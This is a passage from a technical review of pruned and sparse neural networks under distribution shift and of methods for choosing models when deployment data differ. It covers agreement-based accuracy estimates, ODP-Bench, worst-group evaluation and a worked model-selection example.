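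| Network | Blocks removed | Corrupted images | CIFAR-10.2, the rebuilt test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 | 1 | +1.13 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-32 | 3 | −0.05 | −1.15 |
| ResNet-32 | 4 | +1.61 | −0.65 |
| ResNet-56 | 3 | +0.59 | +0.70 |
| ResNet-56 | 4 | +3.73 | +1.75 |
| ResNet-56 | 5 | −0.16 | +0.70 |
| ResNet-56 | 12 | +1.98 | −1.95 |

On CIFAR-10.2, moderate pruning improved the accuracy of ResNet-56 but not of the shallower ResNet-32, even when the cuts were of similar relative size. Removing five blocks from ResNet-56 reduced its computation by 19% and raised accuracy by 0.70 points, while removing three from ResNet-32 reduced its computation by 20% and lowered accuracy by 1.15 points. Cutting ResNet-56's computation by 45% lowered its accuracy too.

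Much of this could be due to chance. Every difference on CIFAR-10.2 is a multiple of 0.05 points, which fits a test set of 2,000 images. At 85% accuracy, a score on that many images has a standard error of 0.8 points. The results on corrupted images follow no clear pattern in either network, as Jordao and colleagues acknowledge.

### The accuracy gap at different sparsities

The next table gives the accuracy gap, in percentage points, for the experiments that report both ID and OOD accuracy. A dash means the experiment lacks the results needed to calculate the gap at that sparsity.

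| Network and method | Shift | Dense | 10% | 20% | 40–60% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, learning-rate rewinding | CIFAR-10-C | 21.4 | – | – | – | 19.9 | 19.5 | 20.1 |
| ResNet-18, weight rewinding | CIFAR-10-C | 21.4 | – | – | – | 20.5 | 20.9 | 20.8 |
| ResNet-18, edge-popup | CIFAR-10-C | 21.4 | – | – | – | 20.0 | 18.1 | 19.3 |
| ResNet-50, domain-aware pruning | PACS, new style | 11.6 | – | – | – | 11.0 | – | – |
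| ResNet-50, domain-aware pruning | OfficeHome, new style | 14.7 | – | – | – | 16.1 | – | – |
| VGG-16 for labelling pixels, SET | Corrupted photographs | 8.9 | 8.3 | 8.3 | – | – | – | – |
| DeiT-B, dynamic sparse training | ImageNet-C | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |

Most of the gaps shrink slightly, but the table is missing too many results to show how sparsity interacts with architecture. All the complete rows are for convolutional networks, and no network has results at both low and high sparsity. Wu and colleagues report only OOD accuracy for DeiT, the only transformer. At 95% sparsity, edge-popup's gap is two points smaller than the dense network's, but its OOD accuracy is slightly lower.

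### Rare classes and difficult examples

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker and colleagues asked whether the small loss of accuracy from pruning is spread evenly. A drop of half a point in average accuracy matters little if every class loses half a point, but it could also come from large losses in a few classes. They found that the images on which pruned and unpruned networks tended to disagree were harder than average for both networks and people. Heavy pruning also affected classes and examples far more unevenly than quantisation, which keeps every weight but stores it with less precision. They therefore advise caution before using compressed networks in sensitive areas.

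Pruning can raise a network's average accuracy while lowering its accuracy on rare examples. Suppose that pruning removes some noise from the network's decisions, which helps on common examples, but also removes weights that the network needs for rare ones.

| | Dense network | Pruned network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on common examples | 95.0% | 95.5% |
| Accuracy on rare examples | 60.0% | 52.0% |
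| Average if 5% of examples are rare | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Average if 30% of examples are rare | 84.5% | 82.5% |

When rare examples make up 5% of the data, the pruned network's average accuracy is higher than the unpruned network's by less than 0.1 points. After a subpopulation shift raises that share to 30%, it is two points lower. Measuring worst-group accuracy would reveal this loss, but a benchmark such as CIFAR-10-C would not, because blur and noise don't change each group's share of the data.

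The results also differ because the methods differ. Hooker and colleagues used gradual magnitude pruning, which also lowered OOD accuracy in Diffenderfer and colleagues' experiments. The reported gains come from other methods, such as lottery-ticket pruning and dynamic sparse training. But the main results for these methods are averages over all classes, so they do not show that the methods preserve accuracy on rare classes.

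Sparse training can also be combined with reweighting to help disadvantaged groups. Wu and colleagues cite one such method, REST (2023), which improved accuracy on biased data. Reweighting can improve group accuracy by itself, so this result is not evidence that sparsity alone would.

### Testing the explanations

Sazdar and colleagues attribute their gains to removing domain-specific weights. They tested this by setting α to zero, so that the method still learned a mask but ignored whether the domains agreed. At low sparsity, the two versions performed almost identically, so the sensitivity score can't explain why the network improved at 20% or 40% sparsity. At high sparsity, the full method did better on all four datasets tested, so agreement between domains does seem to help once the mask has to remove useful weights.

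Learning the mask appears to matter more. Plain magnitude pruning at 40% sparsity lowered the dense network's accuracy by only 0.1 points on PACS and 0.7 on OfficeHome. At 80% sparsity, accuracy on PACS fell to 46.9%, while domain-aware pruning reached 86.0%. Sazdar and colleagues blame the collapse on the fact that magnitude pruning ignores domains. However, they gave the magnitude-pruned network no further training, whereas their own method adjusted its mask for up to 100,000 steps, so the comparison mainly shows the value of that extra training.

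Wu and colleagues favour the explanation that sparsity acts as regularisation, discouraging a network from fitting unhelpful detail. They removed either the fine or the coarse detail from test images. Networks from dynamic sparse training lost less accuracy than dense networks when fine detail was removed, and about the same when coarse detail was removed. This fits the sparse networks' larger gains on noise, which mostly alters fine detail. Under the most severe noise, one algorithm improved ResNet-50's accuracy by nearly 25% in relative terms, but the absolute gain could be small, such as a rise from 4% to 5%.

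If sparsity acts as a regulariser, that would also explain why augmentation removes most of its benefit, since both would make a network rely less on the same details. The experiments do not show that sparsity is a better regulariser than the alternatives. A dense network with carefully tuned weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, might gain just as much.

A loss of capacity best explains the harm. It fits the findings that pruning most affects difficult images and that large networks tolerate more pruning than small ones. Diffenderfer and colleagues found that edge-popup and biprop kept their advantage up to higher sparsities in larger networks of the same type. They also cite earlier work in which lottery-ticket-style pruning did more harm to smaller networks. Pruning can both regularise a network and reduce its capacity, if the first weights removed mostly fit noise and later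 ones represent features the network needs.

A fourth explanation is that large learning rates produce both sparsity and robustness, in which case sparsity itself may not cause robustness. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* that networks trained with large learning rates relied less on spurious features and were easier to compress. They measured compressibility by removing 10% to 90% of a network's neurons or filters and calculating how much of its accuracy remained on balanced test data, where spurious features no longer helped. The pattern held across several architectures and datasets, including Colored MNIST and Waterbirds.

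Barsbey and colleagues link the effect to confident mistakes on the few training examples where the spurious feature is misleading. Under the standard classification loss, an example's influence is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. In their version of Colored MNIST, colour is misleading for 2.5% of the training images. Suppose a network relies on colour and gives the correct label a probability of 99% when colour helps and 1% when it misleads. The images where colour helps then have a total influence of 0.975 × 0.01 = 0.010, and those where it misleads have 0.025 × 0.99 = 0.025. The misleading images therefore have about two and a half times as much influence as all the others combined, and a large learning rate turns that influence into large changes in the weights.

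This could partly explain why learning-rate rewinding does better than fine-tuning. Rewinding returns the network to a high learning rate in every round, while fine-tuning stays at the low final rate. In Diffenderfer and colleagues' step-by-step experiment, restarting the schedule added 1.7 points to accuracy on corrupted images at the same sparsity. However, Barsbey and colleagues studied spurious features, and robustness to those may have a different cause. Training dense and sparse networks with the same sequence of learning rates would separate the effect of sparsity from that of the learning rate.

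### Choosing between networks for each input

Under shift, the router in a mixture-of-experts model may also send unfamiliar inputs to unsuitable experts. None of the pruning experiments included such a model, but Diffenderfer and colleagues tried a simpler form of routing between complete networks. They trained some sparse networks with AugMix and others with random pixel noise. For each batch of 100 test images, a fixed rule selected only the networks whose augmented training set had the more similar mix of fine and coarse detail.

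With two ResNet-18s at 90% sparsity, this selection rule reached 91.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 89.8% for averaging both networks' answers. With six networks, the advantage shrank to 0.1 points. The rule often chose the less suitable networks for frost and JPEG compression, so a router can choose badly under some shifts even when it improves accuracy on average. The rule based its choice on 100 images with the same corruption, so a learned router that works on single inputs could behave differently.

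### Sparse networks on skewed training partitions

All the experiments in this section trained on pooled data, so they do not show how sparse networks perform when each device holds different classes. Hsieh and colleagues' results for DeepGradientCompression do not show this either, because that method makes the messages between sites sparse but leaves the network dense.

In federated averaging, if each device has its own mask, the server averages networks with zeros in different places, a problem that pooled training does not have. Suppose five devices each independently keep 10% of the weights. About 41% of the weights (1 − 0.9⁵) then remain on at least one device, so the averaged network is only about 59% sparse. If only one device keeps a certain weight, averaging it with four zeros reduces it to a fifth of its value. That weight may be essential for recognising the device's classes,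 and masks would probably differ more between devices with different classes than between devices with similar data.

A shared mask avoids this. The server could prune the averaged network by magnitude, which requires no data, or add random connections as SET does. RigL would be harder to use because it chooses connections by their gradients, which differ between devices that hold different classes.

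To measure the effect of sparsity itself, researchers would need to train dense and sparse versions of the same network on both pooled and skewed data. The network should not use batch normalisation, because its much larger effect would hide a difference of one or two points due to sparsity.

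## How to choose and evaluate a model when deployment data will differ

The best way to choose a model is to measure its accuracy on labelled data from the deployment setting, separately for each important group. If nobody can label such data, agreement between models often gives a good estimate of OOD accuracy, but it can fail when the models rely on the same spurious feature. Warning signs in ID data are less reliable, and their usefulness depends on the architecture and the kind of shift.

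### Which data to select on

Evaluators use validation data to choose between architectures, training settings and the snapshots saved during training. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) compared ID and OOD validation data for choosing snapshots. The networks had to recognise new combinations of familiar attributes, such as a green apple after training on yellow apples and green bananas. The ID validation set was a random 10% of the training images. The OOD validation set contained one combination of attributes missing from the training data.

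On the test combinations, the snapshot with the best in-distribution (ID) validation accuracy scored on average 9.26 percentage points below the best snapshot from the same run. Choosing by out-of-distribution (OOD) validation accuracy gave a shortfall of 9.97 points, and a score that combined the two did not beat ID validation. Part of each shortfall is due to chance, because the best snapshot was chosen by its score on the test set.

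This result concerns snapshots of one network. ID validation was much less useful for comparing architectures. Some of the team's results on I-RAVEN, a dataset of simple shapes, illustrate this.

| Network, trained from scratch | ID validation | OOD validation | Test combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-201 | 100.0% | 80.9% | 25.3% |
| ResNet-101 | 100.0% | 86.7% | 47.4% |
| ConvNeXt-small | 100.0% | 68.7% | 68.8% |
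| A separate network for each attribute | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

In-distribution validation cannot rank these networks. Out-of-distribution validation ranks ConvNeXt last, although it beat DenseNet and ResNet on the test. The out-of-distribution validation set contained only one new combination, which was evidently too narrow a sample of the shift.

A validation set can also have too few examples of the cases that matter. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared methods for correcting networks that rely on spurious features. It limited most datasets to 800 training and 200 validation images. In one version of each dataset, the spurious feature, such as the opacity of a watermark, matched the class in 98% of images. Choosing a model by average validation accuracy therefore favours a network that uses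 only the watermark, even though it would score 50% on a test set with equal numbers of each combination of class and watermark.

Averaging the groups' accuracies removes this bias, but each of the two minority groups had only two validation images. Suppose two models have true accuracies of 60% and 80% on such a group. With two images, the better model scores higher only 46% of the time, the two tie 39% of the time, and the worse model scores higher 15% of the time. With 100 images, the worse model would score higher less than 1% of the time. Delzer and Bender conclude that the shortage of minority examples made model selection unreliable.

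Out-of-distribution validation data are worth collecting if they cover the expected shift and include enough examples of each group. About 100 labelled examples per group keep the standard error of each group's accuracy at or below five percentage points. If the model will be used on later dates or new patients, the validation set should contain dates later than those in the training set, or patients who don't appear in it.

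### Estimating OOD accuracy from agreement

Unlabelled data from the new setting are usually easier to obtain than labelled data, and *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to use them. The agreement between two models is the share of inputs on which they give the same answer, so it can be measured without labels. When OOD accuracy followed a line against ID accuracy on the probit scale, OOD agreement followed nearly the same line against ID agreement. When the accuracies did not follow a line, the agreements did not either.

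| Shift | Accuracy: slope, intercept | Accuracy: R² | Agreement: slope, intercept | Agreement: R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.95, −0.31 | 0.997 | 0.97, −0.27 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.83, −0.23 | 0.995 | 0.87, −0.24 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | 0.95, −0.16 | 0.998 | 0.95, −0.12 | 0.995 |
| Camelyon17, tumours | 0.37, 0.05 | 0.263 | 0.38, 0.08 | 0.226 |

The close match between the two lines appears to be specific to neural networks. Random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers follow the same accuracy line, but their agreement lines have different slopes or intercepts.

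The simpler of two methods, ALine-S, has four steps:

1. Collect several networks trained on the same data.
2. For each pair, measure agreement on ID data and on unlabelled OOD data, and convert both to probits.
3. Fit a line, OOD probit = a × ID probit + b. If the points are widely scattered, do not trust the estimate.
4. Put each network's ID accuracy into the same formula to predict its OOD accuracy.

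Suppose three networks have ID accuracies of 90%, 85% and 80%, and agree as follows.

| Pair | ID agreement | Probit | OOD agreement | Probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 86% | 1.080 | 72% | 0.583 |
| 1 and 3 | 82% | 0.915 | 66% | 0.412 |
| 2 and 3 | 79% | 0.806 | 63% | 0.332 |

The fitted line has slope a = 0.926 and intercept b = −0.422. Network 1 has an ID probit of 1.282, so its predicted OOD probit is 0.926 × 1.282 − 0.422 = 0.764, or 77.8% accuracy.

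The second method, ALine-D, also uses each network's own agreement with the others. For every pair, it assumes that

average OOD accuracy probit = OOD agreement probit + a × (average ID accuracy probit − ID agreement probit).

For networks 1 and 2, the right-hand side is 0.583 + 0.926 × (1.159 − 1.080) = 0.656. The other two pairs give 0.548 and 0.455. Solving the three equations gives the final column below.

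| Network | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy by ALine-S | OOD accuracy by ALine-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 77.8% | 77.3% |
| 2 | 85% | 70.4% | 71.3% |
| 3 | 80% | 63.9% | 63.6% |

Three points are too few to check whether a line fits, but ten networks would provide 45, one for each pair. Snapshots from a single training run can also be used as the networks. With snapshots, ALine-D's average error was 2.2 percentage points on a rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set and 3.6 percentage points on ImageNet-V2.

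With separately trained networks, ALine-D's average error was 1.3 points on satellite images, 2.1 on ImageNet-V2 and 3.9 on CIFAR-10.2. It rose to about five points on the tumour and wildlife datasets, where the line fits poorly. Baek and colleagues' method still beat earlier ones on the tumour dataset. On the wildlife photographs, using each network's average confidence as the estimate was slightly more accurate (4.5 points against 5.0), although Baek and colleagues report that their method did better on both datasets.

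### How well such estimates rank models

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods of predicting OOD performance, using 1,444 trained models and 29 OOD datasets. All ten need only unlabelled test data.

| What the methods measure | Methods |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the predicted answers | ATC, DoC |
| Size and spread of the predicted probabilities | Nuclear Norm, MaNo |
| Whether answers stay the same when the image is slightly altered | Neighborhood Invariance |
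| How far apart the classes lie in the network's features | Dispersion Score |
| An energy score computed from the outputs | MDE |
| Agreement between models | Agreement |
| Distance between the predicted labels and the ID validation labels | COT, COTT |

ATC, for example, sets a confidence threshold on ID validation data and takes the share of OOD examples above it as the predicted accuracy. The next table gives Spearman's rank correlation between predicted and true performance for the four best methods overall. The last column shows how many of the ten exceeded 0.7.

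| Test data | Shift | ATC | Neighborhood Invariance | Agreement | COTT | Above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Synthetic corruption | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNet-C | Synthetic corruption | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 4 |
| NICO++ | Background | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 9 |
| ImageNet-R | Style | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 4 |
| iWildCam | New cameras | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0 |
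| Camelyon17 | New hospital | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.64 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 0.22 | −0.19 | 0.47 | −0.88 | 1 |
| CelebA, hair colour | Worst group | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.16 | −0.83 | 0 |
| CheXpert, chest X-rays | Worst group | 0.05 | −0.79 | −0.53 | −0.85 | 1 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that current methods handle synthetic corruptions well but generally fail on natural shifts. However, nine of the ten methods worked on the natural backgrounds of NICO++ and only four on the synthetic corruptions of ImageNet-C, so the division is less clear than they suggest. Their averages over all ten methods are also too low, because MDE's score mostly falls as accuracy rises, which counts as a failure even where reversing the score's sign would make it useful. Without MDE, the average for CIFAR-10-C rises from 0.75 to 0.92.

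The failure on the last three datasets is more serious. Each test set is the group on which models do worst because they rely on a spurious feature. Most blond people in CelebA's training photographs are women, so networks tend to classify blond men as not blond, with high confidence. A method that relies on confidence then overestimates accuracy. Agreement can fail in a similar way, because networks that all classify cows by their background will give the same wrong answer for a cow on sand.

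COTT probably has a further problem, because every example in these worst groups has the same correct label. A model that labels all the blond men correctly therefore produces labels very unlike the mixed ID validation labels, and COTT predicts a high error for it. Yu and colleagues also tested five other methods on one class at a time in PACS, where no strong spurious feature separates the groups. The average correlation was at least 0.64 for every class. This supports their view that spurious features cause much of the failure, but they did not include COTT in this test.

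Architecture and pretraining also affect the estimates. On PACS, most methods, though not ATC, ranked vision transformers less accurately than ResNet-50s. ATC improved with CLIP pretraining, whereas the agreement method worked best with ordinary supervised pretraining.

### Warning signs in ID data

Some researchers look for warning signs that require no data from the new setting. These signs are measured on a trained network, unlike the training-free proxies used in architecture search. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) studied the features in the layer before the final classifier, where the examples of each class form a cloud of points. Two properties of these clouds proved informative. Effective dimension is roughly the number of directions in which a cloud spreads, counting mainly the points that matter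 for separating the classes. Effective utility runs from 0 to 1 and is low when the network has compressed the clouds inefficiently.

Both appear in a formula for how easily a linear classifier can separate the classes:

N = P × D / (Ψ × (1 + 1/R²)).

Here P is the number of classes, D is the clouds' effective dimension, R is their effective radius and Ψ is their utility. N is the number of random directions needed to keep the classes separable with a probability of one half. For P = 10, D = 5, R = 1 and Ψ = 0.9, N is about 28. Halving D halves N, so compressing the clouds makes the training classes easier to separate, but compression may also remove features that the network would need for other classes.

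To test this, Chou and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with many different settings. They then froze the features and trained a linear classifier on them to recognise the CIFAR-100 classes. The table gives the correlation with accuracy on these new classes.

| Architecture | ID accuracy | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| VGG | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| MobileNet | 0.12 | 0.94 |
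| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

The poster by Chou and colleagues labels the first measure "training accuracy", but it is probably test accuracy, because it is plotted on a scale from 82% to 94% and every network exceeded 99% on its training data.

Chou and colleagues then applied the finding to public ImageNet networks that come with an older and a newer set of weights. The newer weights always have higher ImageNet accuracy. Choosing the weights with higher dimension and utility picked the better set in 92 of 126 comparisons on new datasets (73%). Choosing by ImageNet accuracy was right in about 32% of the same comparisons. Chou and colleagues report 37% for this method, but that figure appears to cover 180 comparisons.

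This advantage is smaller than it looks, because the rule chose the older weights for 13 of the 14 architectures in those comparisons. Always choosing the older weights would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons, only seven fewer than the rule. The rule also did better for convolutional networks, where it was right in 80 of 99 comparisons, than for vision transformers, where it was right in 12 of 27.

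The markers also apply only to new classes. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where the classes stay the same, in-distribution test accuracy was the best predictor.

Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, examined many more measures on corrupted and perturbed CIFAR-10 images. They trained 26 sets of networks, each set sharing one architecture, and used each measure to pick one network from every set. The gap is training accuracy minus accuracy on the altered images, and regret is 0 if the pick has the smallest gap in its set and 1 if it has the largest.

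| Measure, computed from ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Sharpness, scaled to the size of the weights | 0.132 |
| Sensitivity of the loss to small changes in the input | 0.135 |
| Validation accuracy | 0.178 |
| Calibration error, the mismatch between confidence and accuracy | 0.206 |
| Random choice | 0.394 |
| Validation loss | 0.435 |

Sharpness is how much the loss increases when the weights change slightly. Its lead over validation accuracy is uncertain because the 95% intervals overlap (0.084 to 0.188 and 0.111 to 0.255). Nakai and colleagues also left out networks with a training loss above 0.01, a threshold they had not fixed in advance.

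The reliability of calibration measures depended strongly on architecture. Their average Kendall's tau with the gap on corrupted images was 0.36 for a design called Network in Network, 0.09 for a ResNet and 0.04 for a simple three-layer network. Reliability also depended on which training setting differed between the networks. For Network in Network, many measures ranked networks no better than chance when learning rates differed, but did better when only weight decay differed.

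Evaluators can use such measures to decide which networks to test more closely. Neither study gives a reason to prefer a network that scores well on these measures over one with higher measured accuracy on the relevant shift.

### What to report

An average can hide large differences between groups even without a shift. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, studied this in 19 multiple-choice benchmarks for language models. They grouped the questions by how similar a model's predicted probabilities were, then measured how evenly performance was spread across the groups. Their measure, Harmony, gives group i a mass pᵢ proportional to

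wᵢ × exp(−((accuracyᵢ − average)/b)²),

where wᵢ is the group's share of the questions and b adjusts to the typical spread of the accuracies. After scaling the masses to add up to one, Harmony is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log k for k groups. It ranges from 0 to 1.

Removing very similar questions to balance the benchmarks often changed average accuracy significantly on those with low Harmony, such as the medical benchmark PubMedQA. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on those with high Harmony. However, the low-Harmony benchmarks lost more questions, which may explain part of the difference.

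Uzunoğlu and colleagues recommend reporting Harmony alongside average accuracy. Three invented benchmarks, each with four topics, show why Harmony should not replace reporting accuracy for every group.

| Share of questions in each topic | Accuracy in each topic | Average | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 70%, 70%, 70%, 70% | 70% | 1.00 |
| 85%, 5%, 5%, 5% | 70%, 70%, 70%, 70% | 70% | 0.42 |
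| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 90%, 90%, 50%, 50% | 70% | 1.00 |

The second benchmark has low Harmony even though accuracy on every topic equals the average. The third has perfect Harmony even though accuracy differs by 40 points between topics, because every topic is equally far from the average. Worst-group accuracy would reveal this gap. If nobody knows the relevant groups, a search such as OODSelect can suggest some.

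Repeated training runs matter because networks with equal ID accuracy can differ greatly under shift. Camposampiero and colleagues trained ResNet-50 five times to recognise new combinations of shape and size. Its ID validation accuracy was 100% every time, but its test accuracy averaged 10.79%, with a standard error of 10.79 percentage points. That can only happen if four runs scored 0% and one scored about 54%, so a researcher who trained the network once could have reported either result.

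An evaluation should cover several kinds of shift, including at least one in which a spurious feature no longer helps predict the label. It should give both out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy and the gap between in-distribution and OOD accuracy, because a less accurate network can have a smaller gap.

Claims about architecture also require matched pretraining. Someone who only wants the best available model can compare networks with different pretraining.

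### A worked choice between two models

Suppose a farming organisation wants an app that detects diseased leaves in photographs, for use in a region that supplied no training data. It has two candidate networks, A and B, both pretrained on the same data, and has fine-tuned each five times. Before testing, it decides that a network must reach at least 70% accuracy in every known group. Among the networks that do, it will choose the one with the highest average OOD accuracy.

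| Step | Network A | Network B | Choice so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. ID accuracy, average of five runs | 94.0% | 92.5% | A |
| 2. OOD accuracy predicted from agreement | 86.4% | 84.0% | A |
| 3. Accuracy on 2,000 labelled photographs from the region | 86.0% | 84.4% | A |
| 4a. Accuracy on the 1,600 taken in sunlight | 92% | 86% | A |
| 4b. Accuracy on the 400 taken in shade | 62% | 78% | B |
| 5. Accuracy on photographs from older phones | 85% | 84% | B |

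In step 1, accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The standard error of the difference is then 0.4 × √(2/5), or about 0.25 points, so A's lead of 1.5 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

In step 2, the organisation measures agreement between the ten trained networks on unlabelled photographs from the region. The points lie close to a line with slope 0.9 and intercept −0.3, which gives the two predictions. Step 3 confirms them to within half a point. The accuracy gaps, 8.0 points for A and 8.1 for B, are too similar to help with the choice.

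Step 4 changes the choice from A to B. The 95% interval for accuracy in shade is about 57% to 67% for A and 74% to 82% for B, so only B meets the requirement. A had the higher average accuracy because only 20% of the photographs were taken in shade. If s is the share taken in shade, A's average accuracy is 92 − 30s and B's is 86 − 8s, so B is also more accurate on average when more than 27% of the photographs are taken in shade, which could happen in a cloudy season.

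In step 5, the organisation tests both models on a different shift. Model A is still one point ahead on average, but model B reaches 76% in its worst group, so the organisation keeps B. It then tests B once on 1,000 new photographs not used in the selection, and reports 84% on average and 77% in shade.
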